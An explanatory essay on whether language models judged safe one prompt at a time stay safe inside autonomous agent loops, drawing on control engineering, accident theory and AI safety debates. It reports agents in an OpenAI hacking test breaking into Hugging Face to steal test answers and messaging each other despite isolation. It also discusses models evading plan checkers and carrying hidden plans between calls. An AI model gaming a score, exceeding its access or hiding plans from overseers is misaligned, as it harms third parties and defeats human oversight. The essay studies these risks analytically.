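# Whether AI models that only answer prompts stay safe inside autonomous loops

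## How a model that answers prompts is turned into an agent that runs by itself

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text in reply. The first popular products based on such models were chat services, where a person typed a question, read the answer and decided what to do with it. Developers now also run the same models inside ordinary software that builds the prompts, carries out the actions proposed in the replies and stores the results. This software is called a scaffold, or harness. If it feeds each result back to the model as part of the next prompt, with no person approving each step, the arrangement is called an autonomous loop, and it can run for hours. The running system of model, scaffold, tools and stored state is called an agent.

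People often judge a model to be safe after watching it answer prompts one at a time. They disagree about whether that evidence also applies to an agent built from the model, and their arguments draw on a few ideas from control engineering.

### Reactive components

A reactive component maps its current input to an output and does nothing until the next input arrives. A household thermostat, for example, reads the temperature, compares it with its setting, switches the heating on or off, and then stays idle until the next reading.

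A single call to a language model fits the same description. The model takes in text, computes a reply, and stops. Unlike a thermostat, it can give different replies to the same input, because it samples its words. A model used this way is a prompt-driven model, meaning that it produces text only in response to a prompt and keeps no memory between calls. Chat services seem to remember a conversation because the software resends the earlier messages with each new one. Coding agents can work the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex sends the model the full history at every call, so that each request stands on its own.

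### The agent loop, step by step

Bolin's account covers the version of Codex that runs on a programmer's own computer. Its cycle, with small variations, is the one most agents use:

1. The scaffold builds a prompt. In Codex this holds standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of what the agent may touch, the current folder, the user's request and a record of everything done so far.
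2. The scaffold sends the prompt to the model, and the model returns text.
3. The scaffold parses the reply. It contains either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format naming a tool (the command line, say) and what to do with it.
4. The scaffold executes the tool call.
5. It adds the call and its result to the record.
6. It tests a stopping condition, the test that ends a loop: task done, budget spent, limit exceeded.
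7. If the test fails, it goes back to step 1 with a longer prompt.

None of this takes much code. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, print the whole loop for a robot-controlling agent in about twenty lines. Their agent and Codex both check each reply as soon as it arrives and end the task if it contains no tool call. So in the basic design, the model's output determines when the loop ends, unless somebody has added a cap on time or spending.

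Bolin follows one small request, to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the page that introduces the software. Bolin shows the first and last steps. If we fill in plausible steps between them, the task takes four turns, as Wang and colleagues use the word: one turn is one model call plus the action it requests. Bolin uses "turn" for everything between two messages from the user.

On turn one, the prompt contains the request and the standing information. The model replies with a command to print the README, and the scaffold runs it and stores the output. On turn two, the prompt contains all of that plus the README's text. The model replies with a command to add a diagram of a client, a server and a database, and the scaffold runs it, changing the file on disk. On turn three, the model replies with a command to print the file again as a check, and the output includes the new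 diagram. On turn four, the model replies that the diagram is in place and makes no tool call, so the loop ends and control returns to the user.

Suppose the project has no database. By turn four the database appears in the prompt as part of the project's own documentation, and the only sign of its origin is the command that added it a few entries earlier. An agent that opens the README next week for another task will not see that command. In Bolin's example, a person then looks at the diagram and complains that it lacks a bike shed, which restarts the loop with the complaint added. An autonomous loop may run for many turns before anybody looks.

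### What the loop adds to the model

The model's weights, the numbers set during training, are the same after turn four as before turn one. But the agent has several properties that the model alone lacks.

The agent's memory is the record kept by the scaffold. When this record outgrows the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one call, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute. In an early version of this feature, the model wrote a summary to serve as the substitute, and any omissions or errors in the summary carried over into later turns.

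Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the changes it makes on the machine rather than its closing message. Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. It does not sandbox tools that users add from elsewhere, so those tools must include their own safeguards.

A single request to Codex can set off hundreds of tool calls. When agents complete a task, they typically work several times faster than skilled people, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do.

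It can also try again, and here Wang and colleagues give some useful arithmetic. If each step of a task succeeds with probability p, a single pass through n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.85, ten steps in a row come off only 20% of the time. Let the agent check each step and retry it, up to k attempts, with a check that gives the right verdict with probability α. An attempt then leads to a retry with probability r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α, and the chance that the step ends in a success the check has confirmed is

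p* = pα(1 − rᵏ) / (1 − r).

With five attempts and a perfect check, the ten-step task succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. The success rate falls to 82% if the check is right nine times in ten, and to 14% if it is no better than a coin toss, which is worse than never retrying. The formula treats attempts as independent, but Wang and colleagues expect a good scaffold to do better than it predicts by diagnosing each failure before the next attempt.

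People build loops because retrying lets the same model finish far more work without getting better at any single step. But the retry rate includes a term, p(1 − α), for actions that worked but that the check misread as failures, so the agent repeats them. With p at 0.85 and α at 0.9, that is 8.5% of attempts. Repeating an action is harmless when the agent is reading a file, but it can send a payment twice.

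Lastly, the model's outputs feed into its later inputs, as the invented database did. In an autonomous loop, more and more of the prompt comes from the model's earlier replies and their consequences rather than from a person. A test that used prompts written in advance would not have included this material.

### Closed loops, loop gain and delay

In engineering, a closed loop is an arrangement in which a system's outputs change its later inputs. A thermostat connected to a boiler is in a closed loop, because the heat it switches on changes the next temperature it reads. This loop is benign, and it is the reason for having a thermostat. When a draught cools the room, the heating comes on and reduces the disturbance.

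Whether a loop is benign depends on its gain, the factor by which each pass through the loop multiplies a disturbance. After n passes with gain g, a disturbance of size d becomes d × gⁿ. A gain of 0.5 shrinks it to about 0.1% of its original size in ten passes, while even a gain of 1.1 increases it to about 117 times its original size in fifty.

Delay can also keep a loop from settling, even when its rule is otherwise sound. For example, a controller might add or remove heat once a minute to correct exactly the error it reads. With a current reading, a room one degree too warm reaches the right temperature a minute later, but if the reading is a minute old, the error runs 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 and keeps swinging indefinitely. If each correction is a fifth too strong, the room still settles with current readings, but with minute-old readings the swings grow by nearly a tenth every minute.

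*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, by the biologist Michael Eisen (2011), describes a very clear case of gain above 1 involving two booksellers. A member of Eisen's laboratory went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. The next day both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million. Eisen kept watching the prices and worked out the sellers' rules. Once a day, a seller named profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

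Multiplying the two gives a loop gain of about 1.268 a round, which doubles the price roughly every three days. At that rate, a $100 copy passes $23 million on the fifty-second round. Eisen's figures fit this closely. The more expensive copy rose from $3,536,675.57 to a peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, the increase that eight rounds would produce.

Each rule makes commercial sense. Eisen supposes that profnath had a copy and wanted to offer the lowest price by a small margin. Bordeebook probably had no copy, and charged enough to cover buying one elsewhere if an order came in. If the rival's price is fixed, either rule sets one sensible price and keeps it. If bordeebook had added a tenth of a percent instead of 27%, the product of the two factors would have been just under 1 and the prices would have fallen slowly. The problem arose only when the two rules responded to each other, so testing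 either program alone against any list of rival prices would have shown it working as its owner intended.

The loop had no stopping condition. Eisen remarks that neither seller's program checked whether its prices were sane. A ceiling of $1,000 in either one would have halted a climb from $100 within about ten rounds. The climb ended when a person intervened. Profnath noticed, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), and on 19 April profnath's copy fell to $106.23. Bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97, the same multiple of profnath's price as before, so bordeebook's pricing rule had not changed. Each round took a day, which left plenty of time to notice. At one round a second, the climb from $100 would have taken under a minute, and automated trading runs faster than that.

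An agent's loop carries text, files and the state of other people's computers, so nobody can calculate its gain from two multipliers. The gain probably differs from one kind of error to another. If an agent makes a typing mistake in code and then runs the code, the error message comes back and the agent can fix the mistake on the next turn, so the gain for that mistake is close to zero. If an agent invents a database that passes into the documentation, and from there into plans and further code, the gain may well be above 1. Wang and colleagues note that software automatically gives coding agents prompt, reliable feedback through error messages and test results, while the physical world gives a robot no such feedback. Much office work probably lies somewhere between the two.

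### How long agents now work unattended

The more turns an agent takes before a person checks its work, the more a gain above 1 can compound. The best-known relevant measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that an agent is predicted to complete 50% of the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 it was about an hour. They found that it was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

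The 27-hour time horizon measures task difficulty in human working time, and METR warns against reading a time horizon as how long an agent can act on its own. Agents work several times faster than people, so an agent working at five times human speed would spend a little over five hours on a 27-hour task. Half of such runs fail, and an agent that fails can keep acting on its surroundings until something stops it.

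ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in those times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Messier work also gives lower figures. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its agents could, under human direction, carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, the company's own data showed agents finishing 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares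 such internal data with horizons inferred from a general capability score, and finds the inferred ones 33 times too long for OpenAI at an 80% success rate. The figure of 33 is shaky because it depends on a conversion between two scales, but the direction is sound, since METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks. A fair reading is that agents now commonly work for hours without help on tidy technical tasks but need a person sooner on ordinary work.

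### The question

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a specific system is safe enough for a specific use. For an agent, that system includes the scaffold, the tools and the stored state, so evidence about the bare model can support only part of the argument. The safety case also has to establish which reasons for thinking a prompt-driven model safe still hold once a scaffold turns its outputs into its next inputs, and what must replace the others.

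## The case that a prompt-driven model stays safe in a loop

The view that a language model stays safe when software runs it in a loop goes back to a proposal older than language models. The proposal was that people should build AI as a tool, which works out an answer and leaves any action to its user.

### Tools and services

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this proposal in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation that studied the dangers of advanced AI. The relevant part, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, uses the example of Google Maps, which scores routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can then follow, adjust or ignore it. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery from such a program, because it doesn't maximise any overall quantity that trickery would increase.

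Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as programs that differ in one step. Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the available data. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, while an agent executes the action. In most software the calculation is a separate step, so programmers can have the program do either one next.

By this definition, putting a model in an autonomous loop turns a tool into an agent. Much of the safety in Karnofsky's picture comes from the person who reads the answer, and the loop removes that person. The scaffold also prompts the model again after every action. The philosopher Maarten Boudry writes in *What Does AI Want?* (2026) that if nobody asks current models anything, "they'll just sit there impassively until the end of time", but this is true only of a model by itself.

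The engineer Eric Drexler offered a version of this case that allows for action. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a particular job, in place of one general-purpose agent. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the report imagines a superhuman Google Translate, which would handle puns in hundreds of languages and still be a translation app. The reasoning, according to a review on the blog Bayesian Investor, is that ordinary software engineering produces components whose goals are limited to a specific output, and that a system built from them does not need broader goals.

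Drexler restated the position in January 2026 in *The Resource Frame*, published in his newsletter, AI Prospects. He argues that evolution selected animals that kept themselves alive, whereas training selects systems that perform tasks well, and their own survival is not part of the target. The result is "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when somebody prompts it or gives it a role. For large projects, Drexler would divide the work as organisations do. Some models would draft alternative plans, others would help people compare them, people would decide, and further systems would carry out tasks within fixed limits on authority and resources. A more capable model could then take over a task without gaining more authority.

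Drexler accepts that models can pick up goal-directed behaviour from human writing. He claims that some designs keep capable systems steerable, not that capable systems are automatically safe. One such design would be enough to refute the view that capable AI must become dangerous, but it would not show that any particular agent follows the design. A coding agent that plans, acts and checks its own work, for example, combines roles that Drexler would separate.

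### Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini went further in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), arguing that building agents out of language models makes AI safer. They compare such agents with systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In one experiment, researchers wanted a system to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over. A language agent would receive the instruction in English, and its model would have enough common sense to see that flipping the brick is not stacking it.

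Their main example of a language agent comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident is a scaffold around the model GPT-3.5, with a written backstory. The scaffold records the resident's observations as sentences, then has the model pick out the important ones, draw general conclusions from them, and write a plan for the day. The plan is saved in a file that anyone could open and read. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election, and by evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

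Written as premises, with the part of the system that each one concerns, the argument runs as follows:

1. A model that has learned from human writing interprets a goal in ordinary language roughly as people mean it. (Model)
2. The scaffold stores the agent's goals, beliefs and plans as readable sentences, and these sentences determine what the agent does. (Scaffold)
3. The model's weights do not change while the agent runs, so a call can pass a plan to a later call only through what the scaffold stores. (Model and scaffold)
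4. A single call has no information that its output drives an agent, or about how the agent works, so it has neither a reason nor the means to steer the agent. (Model and scaffold)
5. People, or simpler models working for them, can check the stored plans and stop the agent if a plan looks dangerous. (Scaffold)

The agent will therefore pursue the goal people gave it. A model with a different goal could pursue that goal over time only by leaving a plan where overseers can find it.

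Only the first premise is about the model alone. The argument is therefore that a well-designed scaffold adds safety of its own, not that a safe model stays safe in the loop. Tests of the model alone cannot show that the scaffold does this.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to illustrate how much language agents might reduce the risk. Assuming people build AI that can plan and act across a wide range of goals, Carlsmith put the probability at 0.4 that systems that avoid seeking power are much harder to build than systems that don't. He then gave a probability of 0.65 that some systems meet inputs that trigger power-seeking, 0.4 that this grows until it permanently disempowers humanity, and 0.95 that this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a risk of about 10%. If language agents cut the first and third probabilities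 tenfold and halve the second, the risk falls to 0.05%. If they halve the first and third and cut the second by a quarter, it falls to 1.9%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini chose the sizes of these cuts for illustration, so the results are only as reliable as the premises.

The figures also leave out deliberate misuse. A critic, Yum, objected that AI that is easier to control is also easier for malicious people to use. Kirk-Giannini replied that the original claim was only about humans losing control.

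### Remaining faults as engineering faults

People who hold this view have a second argument, which does not depend on every premise being true. An agent with no hidden aim can still misread a request, repeat a payment or spend all night retrying a test that cannot pass, but engineers already have ways to contain faulty software. They can cap its spending and running time, confine it to a sandbox, or give it read-only access to a database.

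Such a limit works even if no one understands the fault. A payment system that rejects duplicates will reject them whether the agent misread a receipt or lost part of its record. A price ceiling would have limited the two Amazon booksellers' prices in the same way. AI Prospects makes the related point that if goal-directed behaviour arises from particular training methods and design choices, developers can address it by changing them, which would be much harder if it were inherent to intelligence.

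Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggest some precautions. A trusted model such as GPT-4 could grade every plan for danger, and a failing grade would block the agent and prompt an investigation of its model. Or the scaffold could run ten copies of the model and act only if all ten recommend the same plan. This would catch occasional errors, but the copies share the same training and could all make the same systematic mistake. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini prefer to make agents more capable by keeping the model at roughly GPT-4's level and improving its memory and tools.

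Limits are best at containing quantities and access, such as money spent, messages sent and machines reached. They are less effective against bad work done within the model's permissions. The invented database in the README, for example, would have broken no limit. The argument also assumes that caps hold in practice, which is an empirical question.

### The pressure to replace tools with agents

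The best-known objection to the tool proposal is economic. Suppose half the time needed for each trade is spent waiting for a person to approve it. Even an infinitely fast trading program could then only double the speed, so the faster the program gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern combines this argument with the history of "advanced chess", in which people and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

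Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always behave like a tool by taking no action except to answer. It can also choose which data to learn from, run experiments and decide how long to work on a problem. The best agent should therefore match or beat the best tool, given enough experience to learn when acting helps.

Drexler disagreed in 2019 in *Reframing Superintelligence*, which Gwern's reading list describes as arguing that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. Events have favoured Gwern on whether people would keep approving each step, since coding agents now commonly work for hours without approval. But developers increasingly build applications from several specialised models, which supports Drexler's view of how these systems are structured.

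Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can accept most of this, since they were defending a kind of agent. They expected the market to favour language agents, which are capable, take instructions in plain language and give reasons that buyers can follow. They conceded that investment would go to reinforcement learning if it produced better agents, and they suggested using it only in modules for narrow tasks. Developers have instead applied it to the language models themselves.

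### Models trained inside loops

People argued over this development before it happened. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) argued that, for a given level of capability, relying more on scaffolds and less on larger models is safer, because the agent is built from steps that people can understand, connected in ways they can follow. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, replied that the fastest route to good agents was to train them end to end, rewarding success on whole tasks in complicated environments, and that the resulting agents would be hard to audit. Christiano guessed that such training would improve performance marginally at most, and offered to bet that the trend towards readable steps would continue.

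By 2025 the industry had moved some way towards Habryka's prediction. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) describes how reasoning models are trained. They begin as ordinary language models, and a second phase of training then rewards long chains of reasoning that reach correct answers in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check them. The essay warns that goals learned by imitating people may drift under this second kind of training.

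That weakens the first premise. An agent still receives its goal in English, but over many rewarded attempts its model may have learned to satisfy an automatic check instead of the request. The problem of the flipped Lego brick can then recur inside the model. AI Frontiers suggests that this drift is possible but does not measure it, so the premise is doubtful but not refuted. The premise described the models of 2023 better, because they learned more of their behaviour by imitation.

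Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could answer that they were defending one architecture, and that unsafe alternatives do not refute them. This is a fair defense of the architecture, but their risk estimates also assume that people will widely deploy the safe kind of agent. Goldstein has since become a critic of optimism about alignment, the project of giving AI systems the goals people intend. One challenge he raises with Cappelen and Hawthorne is that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones.

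The fourth premise, that a single call has no information about its role, now holds up least well of the five. Training inside loops also undermines this premise, because a model that has practised thousands of multi-step tasks has seen what such prompts look like. Even without this training, a prompt that lists several obvious solutions and explains why each one failed is strong evidence that a loop is running. Today's scaffolds usually make the loop obvious. The Codex prompt, for example, lists the agent's tools and permissions, whereas many calls in Smallville only requested something like an importance score for a memory.

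Defenders of this view can still reply that knowing its role does not give a model a motive to abuse it. A model that recognises during a call that it is part of an agent could steer the agent, but it would still need some aim of its own. Whether long tasks create such aims is a separate dispute. The model would also have to keep its plan going after the call ends.

### Plans that pass from one call to the next

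The weights of a model in an agent such as Codex stay fixed during a run, so this part of the third premise is as true in 2026 as it was in 2023. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini infer that any long-term plan would have to be stored in the agent's memory, where it would not be secret. However, an agent with computer access can also leave text in files, code comments and messages, which overseers would miss if they read only the official record.

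A model may not need to store a plan to keep following it. Its weights are fixed, so every call starts with the same dispositions. If a situation leads the model to a plan, a later call in a similar situation will probably arrive at the same plan. The record would then contain only a series of reasonable-looking actions. This objection is hard to answer by inspecting the model's notes, but it assumes that the model reaches the plan reliably and leaves it out of its written reasoning each time.

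How much a model can reason without writing it down therefore matters. In the comments on Christiano's post, Habryka predicted that written reasoning would become a less faithful account of how models reach their answers. Another commenter replied that models still struggled to combine even two facts reliably without writing out the steps. The commenter also thought paraphrasing the text would remove most messages hidden in its wording. But paraphrasing keeps the meaning, so it would not stop a model from working out the same plan again in a later call.

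A model's written reasoning can mislead even when the model has no plan to deceive. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that when a prompt hinted at an answer, models sometimes argued for that answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that GPT-4 did not make these errors when they tried similar prompts, and that the model in a language agent would not receive biased prompts. The second reply doesn't apply well to a loop, because the model's earlier conclusions are included in later prompts and can bias it as a user's hint would.

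Readable plans also protect people only if somebody reads them in time. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine an agent mining the seabed, out of contact with its owners, that finds an unknown, apparently intelligent form of life. They accept that it might keep mining but expect its reasoning to stay readable. Since nobody would be in contact with the agent, that would help only a later inquiry.

For agents that people can reach, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest using less capable AI systems to check for dangerous plans. Another commenter on Christiano's post warned that an agent set up to get its proposals accepted may end up exploiting the checker's mistakes. An agent can do this even by retrying blindly. If a checker misses 5% of dangerous plans and its errors are independent, an agent that submits ten dangerous plans has about a 40% chance of getting at least one through. Under Goldstein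 and Kirk-Giannini's proposal, the first rejection would block the agent and start an investigation, but a scaffold that returns each rejection to the model as its next prompt allows all ten attempts.

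## The case that the loop makes the system dangerous

Some writers agree that the model has no plans of its own but still think the loop is dangerous, because the scaffold carries out whatever the model suggests and no person is there to ignore a bad suggestion.

### Plausible text as a source of actions

The computer scientist Cal Newport made this case in a series of essays in the summer of 2026, after agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that stored the answers to the test. Newport (2026) wrote in *Did OpenAI's New Model "Go Rogue"?* that a language model on its own "cannot break into anything", because it needs a scaffold to run the hacking tools.

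Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* argues that the combination goes wrong because training teaches a model to produce text that could plausibly have appeared in its training data, and such text can break norms that people take for granted. A junior engineer told to hack into a test server understands that the point is to test its security, and wouldn't steal the answers instead. A model may well propose stealing them, perhaps because its training data included many riddles with unexpected solutions. This weakness produces invented quotations in a chat, but in a loop such text becomes "the sole driver" of a program with access to powerful tools.

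Developers try to close the gap with further training that encourages some replies and discourages others. Newport thinks this training works for setting a chatbot's tone or blocking obviously dangerous questions but is too crude to teach a model human norms.

Even if the model stays the same, running it in a loop could make it much more likely to do something its owner would forbid. If a fraction q of replies propose such an action, the chance that at least one of n replies does so is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at one in a thousand, someone who reads ten replies has a 1% chance of seeing a forbidden proposal. An agent that executes a thousand replies has a 63% chance of carrying one out. A check that blocks nine in ten forbidden proposals would reduce this to just under 10%. The formula treats replies as independent, but in a loop an agent may notice an early mistake and undo it, or build on it.

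Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?* predicts that agents will build on their mistakes. It compares a long agent run to "actuated telephone", after the party game in which a whispered message changes as it passes from player to player. In the agent's case, the scaffold acts on every version of the message, and after thousands of prompts it is almost certainly pursuing a garbled form of the original goal.

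Newport compares running such a loop unsupervised to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog. If the dog damages the neighbours' cars, nobody says that it has gone rogue. Newport concludes that companies should stop running these loops unsupervised, and that regulators should hold companies strictly liable for any damage. For cybersecurity work, Newport would have a person talk to a model trained on hacking and decide what to do with its suggestions.

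### Safety as a property of the whole system

An older theory of accidents supports Newport's argument. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) that safety is a property of a whole system, not of its parts. An inspector can learn how reliable a valve is by examining it, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it.

An accounts office might run two programs. The first sends each invoice to the second for payment, and sends it again if no confirmation arrives within a minute. The second pays every valid invoice it receives. If the bank takes ninety seconds to confirm each payment, the office pays all its bills twice.

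Each program did what its specification required, so neither failed. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident and thinks such accidents are becoming more common as systems grow more complex. Making the two programs more reliable would not help, because they pay the bill twice when they work as specified. The office needed a rule that the system as a whole never pays a bill twice, and a way to enforce it.

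*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) adds that any controller, human or automatic, relies on a model of the process it controls. Accidents often happen when that model no longer matches the process. The first program's records showed the bills as unpaid when the office had already paid them. An agent learns about its surroundings largely from the record in its prompt, so a faulty summary or an invented database can cause the same kind of accident.

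The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. After studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he concluded that two properties make a system prone to disaster. One is complex interaction, in which parts affect each other in ways that designers didn't expect and operators can't follow. The other is tight coupling, in which each event triggers the next before anyone can intervene. In the accounts office, the complex interaction is between the resending rule and the slow bank, and the coupling is tight because money leaves at once. If the office held payments in a queue until a clerk released them at five o'clock, the clerk could find the duplicates before the money left.

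Perrow (2012) explains in *Getting to Catastrophe* that when a system's parts can interact in unexpected ways and one failure quickly leads to another, small failures will sometimes combine and bring the system down, even though everyone tries hard to be safe. Perrow calls this a normal accident. The remedy is to divide the system into modules, so that a failure in one does not spread to the others. An agent with a command line and an internet connection seems to have both properties, because nobody can list in advance how its tools, files and web pages will affect one another, and it acts faster than a person can follow.

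Leveson and colleagues think Perrow underrates what designers can do. Perrow classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners have very few accidents and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes. This supports only the part of Newport's case that says tests of a model cannot establish that an agent built from it is safe. Engineers may still be able to build a safe loop.

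Perrow's definition of a normal accident also excludes negligence, so he did not count Chernobyl or Fukushima, whose managers had not tried hard to be safe. Several critics describe the Hugging Face break-in in similar terms. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that very basic engineering practices could have prevented the break-in.

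Eryk Salvaggio's *Models Don't Go Rogue*, published in his newsletter Cybernetic Forests, lists the decisions people made. OpenAI switched off the model's safeguards, gave it no way to give up on tasks that no model had ever solved, and left it a route to the internet through a service that fetched software. Nobody monitored the run. Salvaggio objects to the word "rogue" because it shifts blame from these decisions to the machine.

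These critics and Newport agree about who is to blame, but their explanations lead to different policies. If ordinary engineering would have prevented the break-in, companies could keep running loops with better engineering. Newport thinks agents of this type "will inevitably act erratically", in which case better engineering would not be enough. One badly run test cannot show which explanation is right, because it combined an unpredictable planner with poor precautions.

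### Why a self-driving car can run in a loop

Newport does not think that AI in general is out of control, and he cites three powerful systems he considers safe: Tesla's self-driving software, the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, and Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. AlphaFold is a weak comparison because it makes predictions and takes no actions. But a self-driving car runs in a tight closed loop, reading its cameras, steering, and reading them again to check the result, so looping by itself cannot be the hazard.

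In *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, Gordon Worley argues that a closed-loop system, which can observe the results of its actions, can improve without anyone's involvement. A system that cannot observe those results needs a person to improve it, which gives that person a chance to apply some judgement. Worley therefore proposes a moratorium on autonomous systems with no human in the loop, especially AI that improves itself or trains other AI, and guesses that this would make people about 20% safer.

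Worley concedes that open-loop and closed-loop systems are hard to tell apart. Two open-loop systems can form a closed loop when somebody connects them, as the two Amazon booksellers' programs did. A language model with fixed weights can still change its behaviour through whatever the scaffold stores. One commenter added that factories have used neural networks in closed-loop control since the mid-1990s. The factories' engineers limit how far, how fast and in which direction the controller can change each setting.

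A self-driving car's software can only steer, brake and accelerate, while a coding agent with a command line can run almost any program on its machine. The car also gets better feedback, because its cameras record a road that the software can't change, whereas much of what an agent reads is its own earlier output. The car's narrow task also leaves little room for creative interpretation.

Cars and agents also differ in how easily they can reach a safe state. Leveson and colleagues note that even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier may abort a landing, because aborting is almost always safe and requires no knowledge of the wider situation. A car can often reach a safe state by braking to a halt. An agent can usually stop safely too, unless it is halfway through moving a company's records from one database to another.

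Newport argues that the three systems are safe because they use something other than a language model to create and evaluate their plans. Comparing them with hacking agents can't establish this, because they also differ from those agents in their tools, feedback and tasks. Cicero is the closest match to a hacking agent, since a language model writes its messages. Its good behaviour could come from the separate planning program that chooses its moves, as Newport's explanation requires, or from the fact that it can only send messages and move pieces on a board.

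The system that flipped the Lego brick to earn its reward is also evidence against blaming language models alone. It contained no language model, yet it earned the reward in a way its designers had not intended. The mistake was harmless because the system could only move bricks. The range of actions a system can take probably matters more than Newport allows, since it limits the damage from a bad plan, whatever produced the plan.

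### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

A less drastic proposal than a ban is to limit how long an agent may act before it must consult a person. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) describes how such a rule might work. Existing rules often single out models by the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Osogami, a researcher at IBM, objects that agents now get much of their ability from computation done while they run.

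Developers can rule out individually dangerous actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, by limiting what an agent can do, but they cannot be sure that thousands of harmless-looking actions in a row will have a harmless result. Osogami would therefore let an agent take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. A developer would give the regulator a list of permitted actions, a proposed limit on consecutive actions, and safety evidence from shorter runs. That limit could exclude steps with little outside effect, such as the model's internal reasoning.

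This kind of rule works well against compounding errors, such as the Amazon booksellers' prices, because a person sees the error while it is still small.

The evidence would be hard to collect, however. Even 20 permitted actions allow about 10 trillion sequences of ten, so developers could test only a tiny sample. Length is also a rough measure of harm, since an agent can delete a database in one action or harmlessly read a thousand files in a thousand actions. Osogami accepts that length is not a direct proxy for risk and argues only that the number of dangerous sequences grows with length. A cautious limit would also interrupt a lot of ordinary work, because a single request to Codex can set off hundreds of tool calls.

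Osogami would count the joint actions of groups of agents. A central controller could track these actions, or the agents could report them to each other. Osogami has no solution for agents that start cooperating by chance.

### Whether the agents' conduct was garbled

The agents in OpenAI's test were supposed to be isolated from one another, but according to Redwood Research's *Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. Several people who commented on Newport's essay thought this counted against the telephone comparison. One wrote that the agents had devised a few technical goals and pursued them intelligently and persistently. If each loop had been garbling its instructions at random, hundreds of loops should have drifted in different directions.

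Salvaggio's essay offers an explanation that doesn't assume the agents shared a purpose. The 1,200 agents were mostly copies of a single model, a group Salvaggio calls a "stochastic flock". Such copies can catch each other's mistakes, but they can also all make the same one. Newport later corrected the essay to say that OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent loops, and noted reports that the model was tuned towards cooperation. Together these points explain fairly well why the agents behaved alike and left each other messages, but not why they kept making progress.

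A comment on Worley's post suggests a reason. The commenter argued that in a closed loop, as control engineers use the term, a system must receive both its own output and an evaluation of how well that output met some objective. A coding agent gets such an evaluation when it runs tests on its code. This feedback counteracts drift, as a thermostat's does, and can keep an agent working for thousands of turns towards whatever the evaluation measures. In OpenAI's test, that was a score, which stolen answers would raise. Newport's first essay had called the plan to steal them "quirky (but rational)", which fits this explanation better than it fits a garbled message.

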